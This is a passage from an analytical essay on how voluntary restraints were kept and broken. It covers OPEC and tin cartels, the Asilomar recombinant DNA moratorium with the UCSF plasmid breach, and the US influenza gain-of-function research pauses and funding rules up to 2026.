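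For several years Saudi Arabia acted as OPEC's swing producer, the member that cuts its own output to keep the price up when others sell too much. Its production fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985. It then gave up the role and started to win back customers. By the following summer it had more than doubled its output, and the price of crude had dropped from nearly $30 a barrel to around $10. Cheating by other members contributed to the price drop, but so did new oil from outsiders, such as the North Sea producers, and a fall in demand after the price rises of the 1970s, and Saudi Arabia had been absorbing the effects of all three.

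The price war of 2020 began with a sudden fall in demand. OPEC was by then coordinating output with Russia and other producers as OPEC+. In March, as the coronavirus spread, Russia refused to join a further cut. Saudi Arabia responded by offering discounts and raising its output to about 12 million barrels a day in April. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from about $50 a barrel in early March to below $20 in late April, largely because lockdowns had cut consumption. Russia refused publicly, so the breakdown came from an open failure to agree on new terms and did not depend on anyone discovering a hidden violation. By 12 April the same countries had agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world supply.

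Some members have since left altogether. Angola left at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota. On 28 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. Accounts of its motives differ. The Emirates said it wanted to expand its production capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. The Russian journal Внешнеэкономические связи, in *Объединенные Арабские Эмираты объявили о выходе из ОПЕК* (2026), reported a grievance that Arab allies had not protected it properly during Iranian attacks. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, attributed the decision to years of growing tension.

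These explanations are compatible. A country that can produce far more than its quota gives up more and more revenue by complying, and it has less reason to keep doing so if it doubts its partners. The International Energy Agency expects the Emirates to produce more than 5 million barrels a day in 2027. US government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026) suggest how much market share Opec could lose with the country's departure.

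OPEC+ has continued without the UAE. Three months after the withdrawal, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) described the alliance as surprisingly able to act, though its members were still arguing about quotas.

### Cartels that came back

Cartels often broke up and formed again. Copper producers formed five between 1888 and 1968; the first lasted two years and the last nineteen. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they set up a cartel with better means of control in 1894. They founded a stronger one in 1906, which lasted fifty years. Levenstein and Suslow found evidence in several industries that members learned from earlier failures, but sugar producers formed seven cartels from 1926 onwards with no clear improvement.

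On Green and Porter's account, repeated price wars and renewed agreements can be the history of a single cartel with interruptions. This reading seems fair if the members kept meeting during a price war and then returned to similar terms. OPEC's history after the price wars of 1986 and 2020 fits it reasonably well, although members often broke the restored quotas.

After the crash, seven tin producers, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Bolivia, also tried again to limit exports, through the Association of Tin Producing Countries. But Brazil and China, which produced about 40 percent of the world's tin in 1989, were not members, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*. Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* found that sales from those two countries did much to make the association's efforts ineffective.

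The historian John Hillman warns against concluding that commodity control can never work. In a book summarised by the International Tin Association, he points out that the unregulated tin market has also produced extremely low and extremely high prices. His point reasonably defends the aim of control, but it doesn't solve the problem of outsiders. Members can learn to settle quarrels over shares, and Levenstein and Suslow found that bargaining problems sometimes diminish as a cartel gains experience. The danger from outsiders usually grows with time, because high prices encourage them to enter the market, and the longer prices stay high, the more time they have to build mines.

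## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 to 1976, held by a small research field

Molecular biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, but nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria could spread disease, so in July 1974 they suspended some gene-splicing experiments. They had to hold out for only seven months and could invite most of the people likely to do the work to a single meeting, whereas the tin agreements had to cope with outsiders for decades. Nobody has documented a breach of the suspension, but the safety rules that replaced it have a more mixed record.

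### From a phone call to a public letter

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford. Berg's laboratory planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz had described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor, and Pollack feared that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. Months later Berg agreed to postpone the experiment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

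Berg's restraint did not bind anyone else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) made gene splicing much easier. Other researchers began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. Some of them were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and Berg recalled being "really shocked". The moratorium later covered this kind of experiment, so observing it meant giving up work that some of Berg's rivals wanted to do.

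That summer, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg. Its members published their recommendations in *Science* on 26 July 1974 as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which became known as the Berg letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked only that researchers carefully weigh any plans for experiments with other animal DNA.

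The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. This condition was vague, but the committee also called for an international meeting early the next year. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines. Berg and his colleagues conceded that they were judging potential risk from few data, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

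### The Asilomar conference

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the media. On the last day, participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to go ahead with precautions. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, voted against the organisers' document.

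The conference replaced the deferral with graded containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and matched them to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. A few experiments remained off limits, including those using DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and those growing bacteria able to make harmful products in cultures of more than ten litres. The organisers wanted the standards to start strict and change as the evidence improved. Most researchers who had been waiting could now do their experiments within the rules, so they had less to gain by breaking them.

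On the day the conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. The restraint was therefore purely voluntary for only the first seven months, and for the next sixteen it depended partly on NIH's control of grants.

### Why scientists complied

The field was small enough for the organisers of Asilomar to fit researchers who were doing the work or thinking about it, along with outside experts, into one conference. Boyer and Cohen, who had done most to make the experiments easy, had signed the Berg letter. The field's small size was a temporary advantage, because the new technique was spreading. Grace writes that almost anyone who wanted to could by then have produced risky organisms.

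The US government, through NIH and the National Science Foundation, provided most of the funding for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, so researchers knew that breaking the guidelines could cost them their grants. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, makes this point in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time. In July 1974 the guidelines did not yet exist, but a researcher who ignored the Berg letter would probably soon have needed money from NIH, the agency that the letter's signatories had asked to write them. NIH would still control those grants after the moratorium's planned end, so breaking the moratorium was risky even though it was temporary.

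Waiting was also a small sacrifice, because it delayed some of a laboratory's experiments by some months and delayed its competitors by just as long. The promised meeting gave researchers a reason to expect a decision soon, and many were worried about the hazard anyway.

If a researcher had broken the moratorium and published the results, colleagues would have recognised the experiment as one it covered. Publication is a weaker check when the results look the same whether or not the researcher followed the rules.

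### Whether anyone defected

Many scientists protested the Berg letter, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Grace also reports universal adherence.

Cook-Deegan's wording, that no violations are known, is more careful because nobody was checking. The Berg letter did not set up inspections or impose a duty to report, so a laboratory could have run a deferred experiment in late 1974 and kept it secret until the rules allowed such work. Before the final session at Asilomar, the organisers drafted a section on monitoring, but the participants never discussed it. The organisers left it out of the summary statement, partly because it applied mainly to American institutions, and attached an outline of it to their own report.

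There were probably few such breaches or none, since a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice and many of the people involved were afraid. The lack of reports is only weak further evidence, because one of the most closely watched laboratories in the field kept a breach from the public for months under the stricter rules of 1977.

### The San Francisco plasmid

In early 1977 groups at UCSF, Harvard and the City of Hope Hospital in California were racing to clone an insulin gene. The NIH guidelines allowed them to use only plasmids that the agency's director had certified. In January NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a more efficient plasmid, pBR322, but wanted more data before the director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, heard the news through a chain of phone calls and began using the plasmid. Cook-Deegan accepts that Ullrich did not know the difference between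 approval and certification.

The group learned of the mistake on 4 February. It made no new clones after that, but kept growing and examining its existing ones until at least 3 March. Later that month William Rutter, the head of the department, told NIH's deputy director what had happened. They agreed not to disclose it formally, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. In May the university announced that the group had cloned the rat insulin gene, without mentioning the earlier work. According to the group, it had repeated the cloning with a plasmid that NIH certified in April.

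The director of NIH's recombinant DNA office first heard about the breach from a reporter in September. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee had heard rumours through a technician in May, but his committee did not learn enough to recognise a violation. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that, after the story broke, other scientists asked how the group had worked so quickly under such strict rules when a Harvard group was moving much more slowly on similar experiments. UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action.

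Much of this is known only because the university later sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents. In findings from 1995, which Cook-Deegan reprints, the trial judge concluded that the group had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February. He also found that it had kept purified DNA from the forbidden experiments and used the results in its *Science* paper and patent application, where it named the certified plasmid instead. Rutter and Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, testified that they had destroyed the DNA. The judge did not believe them, because in March 1977 they had sent each other registered letters recording a decision to keep it.

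The judge refused to let the university enforce the patent. On appeal, the university disputed that it had used pBR322 for the published work. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit wrote that the group "appears to have" used it, but held that neither this nor breaking the NIH guidelines affected whether the invention deserved a patent. The court reversed the penalty, although the university still lost its claims under that patent because it had not described the DNA adequately.

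The breach was harmless. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and NIH certified it in July. But the episode is discouraging evidence about whether compliance can be verified. If the trial judge was right, publication in *Science* did not expose the breach, because readers knew only of the plasmid that the researchers chose to name. The public found out almost eight months after the group did. NIH's deputy director knew in March, but NIH had reason to avoid a scandal while Congress was considering bills to regulate the research.

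### Two other investigations

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary", so he was an obvious suspect when an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators eventually cleared him of breaking the guidelines, but NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months in the meantime. His official penalty for a missing document was heavier than the San Francisco group's for using an uncertified plasmid.

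Martin Cline, the physician who put recombinant DNA into patients abroad, was treated much more harshly. He had resisted outside review of his plans because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. He treated the patients in July 1980, rumours spread among blood specialists, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. NIH could punish him for experiments in Israel and Italy because its guidelines covered any DNA made with federal money. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to certain research proposals, including any request for NIH funds. Cook-Deegan thinks Cline's violations of the rules protecting patients were much more serious than his breach of the DNA guidelines, so the penalties are a poor guide to how he would have been punished for the DNA breach alone.

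Both real breaches came to light through gossip and journalists. This kind of detection depends on colleagues who know enough to be suspicious and are free to talk. It took about three months in Cline's case and more than twice as long in the San Francisco group's.

### Companies in the insulin race

The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money, but privately funded researchers followed them anyway, according to both Cook-Deegan and Grace. By 1980 Genentech, a biotechnology company, and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting proposals to NIH's advisory committee. The committee was also writing safety standards for large-scale production, which the Asilomar participants had identified as a future problem. Its members had to decide whether to meet in private when a company wanted to protect trade secrets.

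Companies had several reasons to cooperate. Grace lists the risk of legal liability and of future legislation among the factors that seem to have mattered. NIH's review could also help companies, and Fredrickson was later satisfied that the committee had helped prevent delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory. Compliance was also becoming easier, since NIH was about to relax the rules.

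The companies' record should still be read with some caution, because they chose what to submit. Evidence from San Francisco shows how commercial pressure could work against the rules. Goodman contacted Eli Lilly on 9 March 1977, eight days after NIH had confirmed that pBR322 was not certified, and met Genentech three days later. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The trial judge found that commercial interests had driven the group's continued use of its results, although Rutter had told a Senate subcommittee otherwise. The lack of certification was evidently an obstacle to a deal, but the people involved hid the problem.

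NIH also lost influence over the field as private funding grew. In 1986 the federal government spent $6.8 billion on health research and industry spent $6.2 billion, according to figures Walters cites. By 1995 industry was spending $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion. A moratorium enforced mainly through federal grants would have been much weaker by then.

### Cambridge and the loosening of the rules

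The NIH guidelines did not reassure everyone. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, banned recombinant DNA research until its citizens and council were satisfied that it was safe. A citizens' committee investigated, and the council lifted the ban in early 1977 after a bitter debate. The city then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Several other local governments also imposed moratoria.

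Elected officials imposed these moratoria on scientists who had already accepted NIH's rules, so the moratoria were not voluntary. Each one applied only to laboratories within the city's borders, so Cambridge could delay its own researchers but not their rivals in San Francisco. However, Cambridge let people who had nothing to gain from the research decide whether it could resume, and they allowed it.

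Relaxing the national guidelines took longer. Walters thinks the main defect of the 1976 version was the lack of a clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them. Fredrickson adds that the rules limited experiments so severely that it was harder to find out how large the risks were. By the start of 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, was worried that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

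NIH added members from a wider range of backgrounds to its advisory committee in late 1978 and loosened the rules rapidly in the early 1980s. Some Asilomar organisers wanted to go further, abolish the committee and make the remaining requirements a voluntary code. Fredrickson kept the committee but relaxed the guidelines again. By about 1982 the committee had essentially finished the task set for it at Asilomar, and local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

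Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. He helped to run the system and admired it, so others might estimate a longer delay. Even by his estimate, the rules that followed the moratorium delayed scientists much more than the moratorium had. Scientists now generally agree that the research was fairly safe, though Grace found them divided over whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975.

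### Whether Asilomar protected the public or the scientists

Critics argue that the scientists chose a question they could answer themselves and so kept control of the field. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, objected that the participants concentrated on experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and possible misuse outside universities. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue more broadly that such meetings let the developers of a technology shape both its regulation and public opinion about it. They cite Ben Hurlbut, who argues that the public's ideas of the common good should guide a technology, and that those who stand to profit from it should not decide alone.

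The way the organisers ran the conference gives this criticism some support. They and their session chairmen chose the participants, reporters had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting ended, and the organisers recommended against copying or distributing the tapes. Avoiding legislation was also an important aim for many scientists.

Berg and colleagues wrote in their report that they limited attendance at Asilomar to get a frank and searching discussion of the risks. Berg later argued that the meeting had succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could address. He also told Grace that scientists had won public trust by raising the dangers themselves and accepting strict rules. He thought they would not have had that trust if someone else had raised the issue against them.

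The charge that scientists were protecting themselves explains who wrote the rules better than it explains how strict the rules were. Scientists accepted limits that slowed their own work for years, although some of the most prominent voted against them. The narrow agenda made the moratorium much easier to end, because researchers could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. No experiment could settle whether people should alter human genes. If the organisers had made the moratorium depend on that question, it might never have ended on terms both sides would accept.

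Anyone who makes this defence concedes much of the critics' case, because the organisers set aside the questions on which scientists had no special authority. The defence also depends on circumstances that soon changed. In 2000 many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting with philosophers, lawyers and officials. Blue and Hogan report that the participants considered the 1975 model no longer appropriate, because opinion about biotechnology had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

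## Influenza research pauses, from researchers' consent to funders' control

In 2012, influenza researchers followed the Asilomar model and voluntarily suspended experiments that could make a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They ended the moratorium after a year, over the objections of scientists outside their field. In 2014 the US government began its own pause by withholding money, and it has relied mainly on funding rules to control such research ever since.

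### The dispute over two papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH had helped pay for both projects. Scientists call this kind of work gain-of-function research because the altered organism gains a new or stronger trait.

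Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that someone might use the results to make a weapon, or that the altered virus might escape, and some thought nobody should have done the experiments.

The two sides fought first over publication. On 20 December 2011 the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to print only the main conclusions of the two papers, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The government was following advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee with no power over journals. The board changed its advice after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012. The Dutch government had also told Fouchier that he needed an export permit to publish, and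 a Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013.

### A year without transmission experiments

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still unpublished, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, 2012). Leading specialists from Europe, North America, Japan, Hong Kong and mainland China signed the letter, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), and several signatories worked for the US government.

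The researchers promised to stop work that would make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals. They would also stop experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). All other influenza research could continue.

In the letter, the researchers said they were pausing to allow time to explain the public health benefits of their work, describe their safety measures, and let governments and other organisations review their policies. The gene splicers of 1974 had feared the hazard itself, but the influenza researchers wrote of "a perceived fear" that the viruses might escape, as The Independent reported. One participant quoted by Herzog and Parson said that the public had reacted with horror and needed reassurance. People who pause for this reason will want to resume once public pressure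 eases, whatever anyone has learned about the risk.

The pressure did not ease within 60 days, and in March the researchers extended the moratorium indefinitely. The World Health Organization and several countries worked on safety guidelines, and NIH held a two-day international workshop in December. In January 2013 Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues announced the end of the moratorium in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They wrote that it had achieved its aims in some countries and was close to achieving them in others.

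Researchers were to resume the work only in countries whose governments had settled the conditions for it. The United States had not, so laboratories there had to wait, as did foreign laboratories that wanted American money for it. New federal rules followed within weeks. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, reported that scientists would have to meet new requirements to get federal money for experiments with H5N1 and 14 other dangerous agents.

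### Who could have defected

Any group with samples of the virus, a high-containment laboratory and the right skills could have done the experiments, whether or not it had signed. The two papers, published about halfway through the moratorium, made this easier. The letter set up no inspections or penalties, so compliance depended on reputation and on what funders might do.

Herzog and Parson report no breach, which is plausible because the signatories had little to gain from one. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already secured priority for the most important result, so they lost less by waiting than a rival who hoped to follow them. As with gene splicing, publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. Many of the researchers also depended on NIH, which was deciding what it would fund in future.

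Waiting was a greater burden than in 1974, because the moratorium lasted six times as long as the researchers had promised and nobody knew when it would end. They let work resume country by country, so that laboratories with approval did not have to wait until every country had rules. A laboratory in Rotterdam could therefore start before one in Wisconsin, which put pressure on the US government to decide.

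### Why critics thought the terms favoured insiders

The researchers who wanted to do the experiments set the scope of the moratorium, extended it and decided when it had met its aims. They could meet the first two aims, explaining the work's benefits and describing the safety measures, just by making their case. The terms did not require anyone to find that the work was safe enough to continue, and a risk assessment that NIH had called for was still unfinished when the moratorium ended.

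Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, wrote in *Nature* that many influenza scientists had used the year for "an academic exercise of self-justification" when they should have sought advice and listened. According to Herzog and Parson, only one meeting that year included a broader range of participants. At that meeting, a former president of the Royal Society said lifting the moratorium was probably more dangerous than keeping it.

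The researchers could fairly answer the charge of haste by saying that they had waited much longer than they first offered and had left the final decision to governments. But that doesn't address the complaint about who took part. This was a serious failing for a moratorium meant to manage risk, because many outsiders remained unconvinced that anyone had assessed the danger properly.

The moratorium also covered only one kind of virus. In August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and colleagues announced plans for similar experiments with H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had begun infecting people in China that spring.

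### The funding pause of 2014

A series of accidents in American government laboratories then made it harder to argue that careful scientists could contain any virus. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's campus. CDC also disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated samples of a milder influenza virus with H5N1 and sent them to another laboratory. The recipients noticed the contamination in May, but CDC's director did not hear about it until July.

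Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved gain-of-function research. The accidents mattered because some of the best-equipped laboratories in the country had made elementary mistakes, and because CDC's management had taken more than a month to learn of one. The same month, a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that could create new pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks objectively.

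On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for research that scientists could expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. The government also asked everyone already doing such work, with or without federal money, to stop voluntarily while it reviewed the risks. An agency head could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

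The pause initially stopped 21 NIH projects, and NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. MERS researchers, for example, argued that they needed modified strains to test treatments in animals. The exemption of nearly half the projects suggests that the original scope was too wide. It also shows that a funder, unlike a group of volunteers, can examine each project and release the safer ones without asking every other laboratory to agree.

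Meanwhile NIH commissioned an independent study of the risks and benefits. In 2016 the biosecurity board proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small subset of experiments it thought risky enough to need extra federal oversight. These were ones that might produce pathogens both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) described the replacement as an extra layer of review before a final funding decision. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, would use a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal NIH referred. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the new policy's principles reasonable but thought the review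 process needed strengthening.

The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The small number could mean that few scientists proposed anything dangerous, or that NIH's staff seldom recognised or referred dangerous proposals. The public could not tell which, because HHS released little about the process. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that HHS standardise its terms and disclose the expertise of its reviewers. HHS had done neither by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

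### The argument over Wuhan

The most bitter dispute about these rules concerns research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. From 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, funded EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan institute, where some of the experiments combined parts of different SARS-like viruses. The funding pause covered SARS, but NIH let the work go ahead.

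Critics say that NIH therefore kept funding gain-of-function research during its own pause. *Reason* adds that the HHS panel should have vetted the experiments after 2017 but never did. If they are right, the controls failed in the kind of case they were meant for.

NIH officials replied that the pause applied only to work that researchers could expect to make a virus more dangerous, and that nobody had shown the bat viruses in question infected people. In October 2021 NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that one altered virus had made laboratory mice sicker than the original had. He called the result unexpected and said EcoHealth had not reported it promptly, although its grant required it to. He also said the viruses were too different from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have been its source. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*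 (2024) likewise described them as only distantly related to SARS-CoV-2.

Much of the disagreement is about the definition. GAO counts any research that changes a microorganism's traits in a way that could increase the risk of human illness or death. Critics have a good case that the work met that standard, but NIH could argue that it fell outside the narrower wording of the pause. Officials in the agency that wanted the research had to predict its results, then relied on the grantee to tell them if they were wrong. That was a serious weakness in the controls, even if NIH read its rules correctly. HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025, long after the experiments.

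Whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic is a separate question. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely came from gain-of-function research. One of the eight experts it interviewed thought such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another thought an accident was possible but found other explanations plausible too. The complaint about NIH's oversight would stand even if the virus came from an animal market, and a laboratory origin alone would not show that American money had paid for the experiment responsible.

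The argument remains heated in Congress. In July 2026 Anthony Fauci, who had run the institute that funded EcoHealth, declined to answer dozens of questions from senators about his handling of the pandemic, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

### New rules in 2024 and a new suspension in 2025

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, partly because of the Wuhan dispute. It would require special review for more experiments, though fewer than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists would have covered. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in *The New York Times*. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects.

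That policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told his science office to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH issued instructions in June. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for such projects in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. The order applied even to collaborations in which no money changed hands.

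NIH paused 40 projects in 2025. About half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of a report in *Science* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous new outbreak. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the pathogens directly. The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus, but the 2025 suspension relied on a general description of danger, and NIH applied it to work that had worried few critics of gain-of-function research.

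The replacement policy was due in September 2025 but came out on 20 July 2026. *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research could cause significant harm to society and aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen.

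If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, an agency can still fund it after an independent board has reviewed the plan and any changes needed to keep it out of the banned category. Before this board existed, funding agencies decided for themselves which of their own projects needed special scrutiny, an arrangement that critics of the Wuhan grants had attacked.

Every applicant must state in writing whether the proposed work falls into either category. The board can audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. Researchers who unexpectedly produce a forbidden result must stop and notify the government within 24 hours. Researchers who violate the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it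 easier to sue them for fraud over a false certification.

These are much stronger tools than the 2012 letter had, but the government could not use them until it had a review board and detailed guidance. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue the guidance, deadlines that fell in October and November 2026. Until both were in place, the projects already on NIH's list would stay suspended, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The suspension therefore has a condition for ending, but the timing depends on how quickly the government finishes this work, and scientists with harmless projects on the list cannot speed it up. The government had already missed its first deadline by more than ten months.

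Scientists object mainly to the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reported Lipsitch's view that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that researchers run experiments because they cannot predict the results. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps prevent and treat illness.

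The same administration wants to replace the safety guidelines that came out of Asilomar, which cover only recombinant and synthetic genetic material. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a draft that would cover all biological hazards and relax the requirements for low-risk research.

### What a funder can and cannot reach

How strongly a funding rule binds researchers depends on where else they could get money. The table compares how widely the 2014 pause and the 2026 policy apply to research of the kind they forbid.

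| Who does the research | 2014 pause | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| American university with a federal grant for it | No new money, and a request to stop current work | No federal money |
| American university using private money | Request to stop | Must monitor the work and report it to its main federal funder each year |
| American company with no federal money | Request to stop | Encouragement to adopt similar oversight |
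| Foreign laboratory with an American grant | No new money, and a request to stop current work | No federal money |
| Foreign laboratory with no American money | No control | No control |

The second row shows how a funder can influence more than the projects it pays for. Few American research universities can do without federal grants, so the government can make the grants conditional on reports about everything else the university does. A company that has no federal grants and wants none can ignore this. The 2026 policy warns that refusing to adopt similar oversight may affect a company's eligibility for future grants, but this matters only if the company expects to apply.

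According to the policy's first footnote, ending all such research in the United States would require further legislation. The 2025 order had asked for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk, but the July 2026 policy left the question to a working group. The Senate's proposed *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a permanent statutory board, but GAO says the board would review proposals for federal funding, so it would not cover privately funded work either.

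Private money may be less of a problem here than it was for gene splicing, because research on how a virus might become more transmissible has no obvious product like insulin. GAO's eight experts split evenly on whether such work had helped develop vaccines and treatments, though seven agreed that it had advanced scientific knowledge. Herzog and Parson found that limits on federal money for embryonic stem cells most harmed early research too far from commercial use to attract other funders. By the same logic, a US funding ban should stop most American research on transmissibility in influenza, even though that research remains legal.

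That also makes a mistaken ban more harmful, because nobody else is likely to fund useful work that the government has stopped. H5N1 has been spreading among American dairy cattle, and CDC had counted 41 human infections linked to dairy herds by December 2025. Health officials are watching the virus for mutations that would help it spread between people. Defenders of the 2012 experiments say the work identified some mutations to look for. Critics answer that nobody can know whether a strain made in a laboratory will occur in nature.

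Laws can regulate private laboratories directly. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold, use and transfer certain dangerous pathogens, whoever pays for the work. In November 2021 HHS added some hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the program's list. But a list covers only organisms that someone has thought to include, and a gain-of-function experiment may create a new one. The 2026 policy therefore defines danger by outcome, which covers new organisms but leaves scientists much less certain about what the rule forbids. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but no such body existed as of December 2025.

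Foreign laboratories are even harder to control. American money gave NIH some influence over experiments in Rotterdam and Wuhan, and the right to request reports. The Wuhan case shows that this right does little when the funder relies on an intermediary to report problems and the laboratory is in a country that won't admit inspectors on request. In response, the 2026 policy cuts off all federal money for life science research in countries of concern. This ensures that the United States won't fund a dangerous experiment there, but it also removes the grant conditions through which American officials might have learned of one or demanded that it stop.

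## Heritable genome editing, a professional norm without an enforcer

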